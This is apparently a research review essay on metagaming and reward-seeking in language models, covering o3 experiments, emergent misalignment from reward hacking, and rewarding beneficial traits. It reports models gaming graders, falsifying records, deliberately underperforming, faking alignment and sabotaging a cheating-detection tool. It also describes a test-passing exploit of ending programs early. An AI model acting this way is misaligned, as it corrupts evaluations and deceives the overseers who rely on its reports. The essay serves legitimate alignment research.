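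The spread of metagaming to unfamiliar tasks supports one assumption behind the argument about variety, that thinking about the grader transfers between environments. It doesn't show that this thinking earned reward. Metagaming could be a hitchhiker like the traits that Soubki and colleagues tracked in small models, reinforced only because it accompanies the careful reasoning that solves hard problems.

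Evidence from Anthropic counts somewhat against this. Højmark and colleagues cite its report on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found that the model's internal activity distinguishes between environments that are easier and harder to cheat in. This distinction grew during training, as did unspoken reasoning about graders. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward. The representation therefore probably helped the model earn reward, although altering a model's internal activity can also worsen its performance for unrelated reasons.

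Metagaming is not the same as reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the o3 experiment, notes that a model may reason about its graders and then ignore what they want. In OpenAI's tests, metagaming occurred alongside both good and bad behavior. On a task that tempted o3 to give a safety board false survey answers, the model reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it had started.

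Later alignment training had mixed effects. The table compares the late version of o3 from the ability training with the model that OpenAI released.

| Task | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly to avoid consequences | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI could not tell whether the apparent improvement in the first row of the table came from o3 learning to act well for good reasons or from o3 no longer writing down its thoughts about oversight. A contrastive-belief test could help distinguish the two because it does not depend on what a model writes about its reasons.

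### When learned cheating spreads

A model can cheat without thinking about reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of an AI in a boat-racing game that went in circles to collect points, though it had no concept of a reward system. A reward-seeker, however, may decline to cheat because it expects the grader to notice. Experiments on cheating therefore test a separate prediction about how far a rewarded habit changes the rest of a model's behavior.

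In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a language model how to cheat on coding tasks, either in invented documents or in the prompt, then trained it by reward in real Anthropic coding environments where those methods worked. One was to end the program early with a signal that made failed tests look like passes.

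The model learned to cheat, and it began to misbehave in ways that had earned no reward. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent.

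How far misconduct spread beyond cheating depended on the training instructions. When the prompt presented cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The model earned reward by cheating with or without these instructions, so reward alone cannot have determined what else it learned.

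The result favors the persona selection model, in which cheating with permission isn't a sign of bad character. A simple desire for reward explains less of the behavior, because cooperating with malicious users brought the model no reward. The sabotage is more ambiguous evidence, since a reward-seeker might want to disable a tool that could catch it cheating.

The behavioral selection model can also explain why inoculation helps, so it isn't ruled out either. But some problems may remain after inoculation. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jan Dubiński and others on how such interventions can hide misconduct that then appears only in certain contexts.

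MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose environments that rewarded cheating. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute looked for the effect outside a company's own training system. Their models included a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo, and they again found broader misconduct after models learned to cheat. The most extreme examples came from models that learned about the cheats from the prompt, but some models trained on documents misbehaved more often overall.

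Reward training can therefore change a small open model's behavior well beyond the rewarded task. This makes small size alone a less convincing explanation for the Olmo 3 result, although learning to misbehave may be easier than learning to act on beliefs about a grader.

In o3, interest in the grader grew without such a spread. OpenAI found very little successful cheating in its training environments over this period. It also found no instances of o3 taking on a villainous character, and no misaligned behavior on some of the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. The late version still broke promises and falsified records, but a model can become more inclined to follow the grader without developing the malicious character that learned cheating can produce.

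### Rewarding beneficial behavior

If rewarding one kind of bad behavior can lead to other kinds, rewarding good behavior might also have broad effects. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this idea in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which OpenAI published in June 2026. With the help of a language model, they wrote training conversations for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, across 12 domains, including medicine, law and engineering.

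In one example, a user preparing a blog post asks about a clinical trial that the AI mentioned earlier but the user cannot find. The AI earns marks for withdrawing the claim, summarizing the evidence more accurately and inventing no new references. The examples were meant to be difficult enough that a refusal or a generally helpful tone would not earn full marks.

The researchers trained two models with the same amount of computing power. The first received only standard reward-training data, and the second received the same data with 5% replaced by the new conversations. On other conversations of the same kind, the first model scored 0.406 on average and the second scored 0.607.

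The model with the added data also did better on 44 of 53 tests that other people had built, which covered deception, cheating, safety and health, among other topics. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

Overlap between the training conversations and the tests could explain part of the gains. In a stricter version of the experiment, the added 5% consisted only of health conversations. That model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating in code and deception in written reasoning. A model trained without any health or science conversations also improved on health tests. A model trained with added data from many domains better resisted prompts meant to steer it toward harm, and it lost less of its good behavior after further training on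 bad medical advice. Jagadeesh and colleagues say the sources of this resistance need more study.

These results fit the persona selection model well. A model that learns to correct a false medical claim is practicing honesty, and a more honest Assistant should also be less likely to cheat at programming. The results also show that longer or broader reward training does not necessarily make behavior worse, because the effect depends on which behavior is rewarded.

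A single good character is only part of the explanation, however. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests to see whether models that did well on one also did well on others. The average correlation between tests was about 0.11, which is more than chance would produce but low enough to suggest that many of the tests measure largely separate tendencies.

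Reward-seeking could also explain the improvement. A reward-seeker could learn from the new conversations that graders now value honesty and caution, and apply this to anything that looks like a test. It would then improve on most of the 53 tests without valuing honesty itself. The health-only result does not rule this out, because a belief about graders can transfer between subjects as easily as a character trait can.

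The contrastive method could separate these explanations. Researchers could teach some copies of both models that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while the developers want honesty, and teach other copies the reverse. All the copies would then take the promise test. If the added conversations made the model that received them more honest, it should keep its promises under either belief. If they mainly taught it what graders reward, it should start breaking its promises once it believes that graders reward finishing the task.
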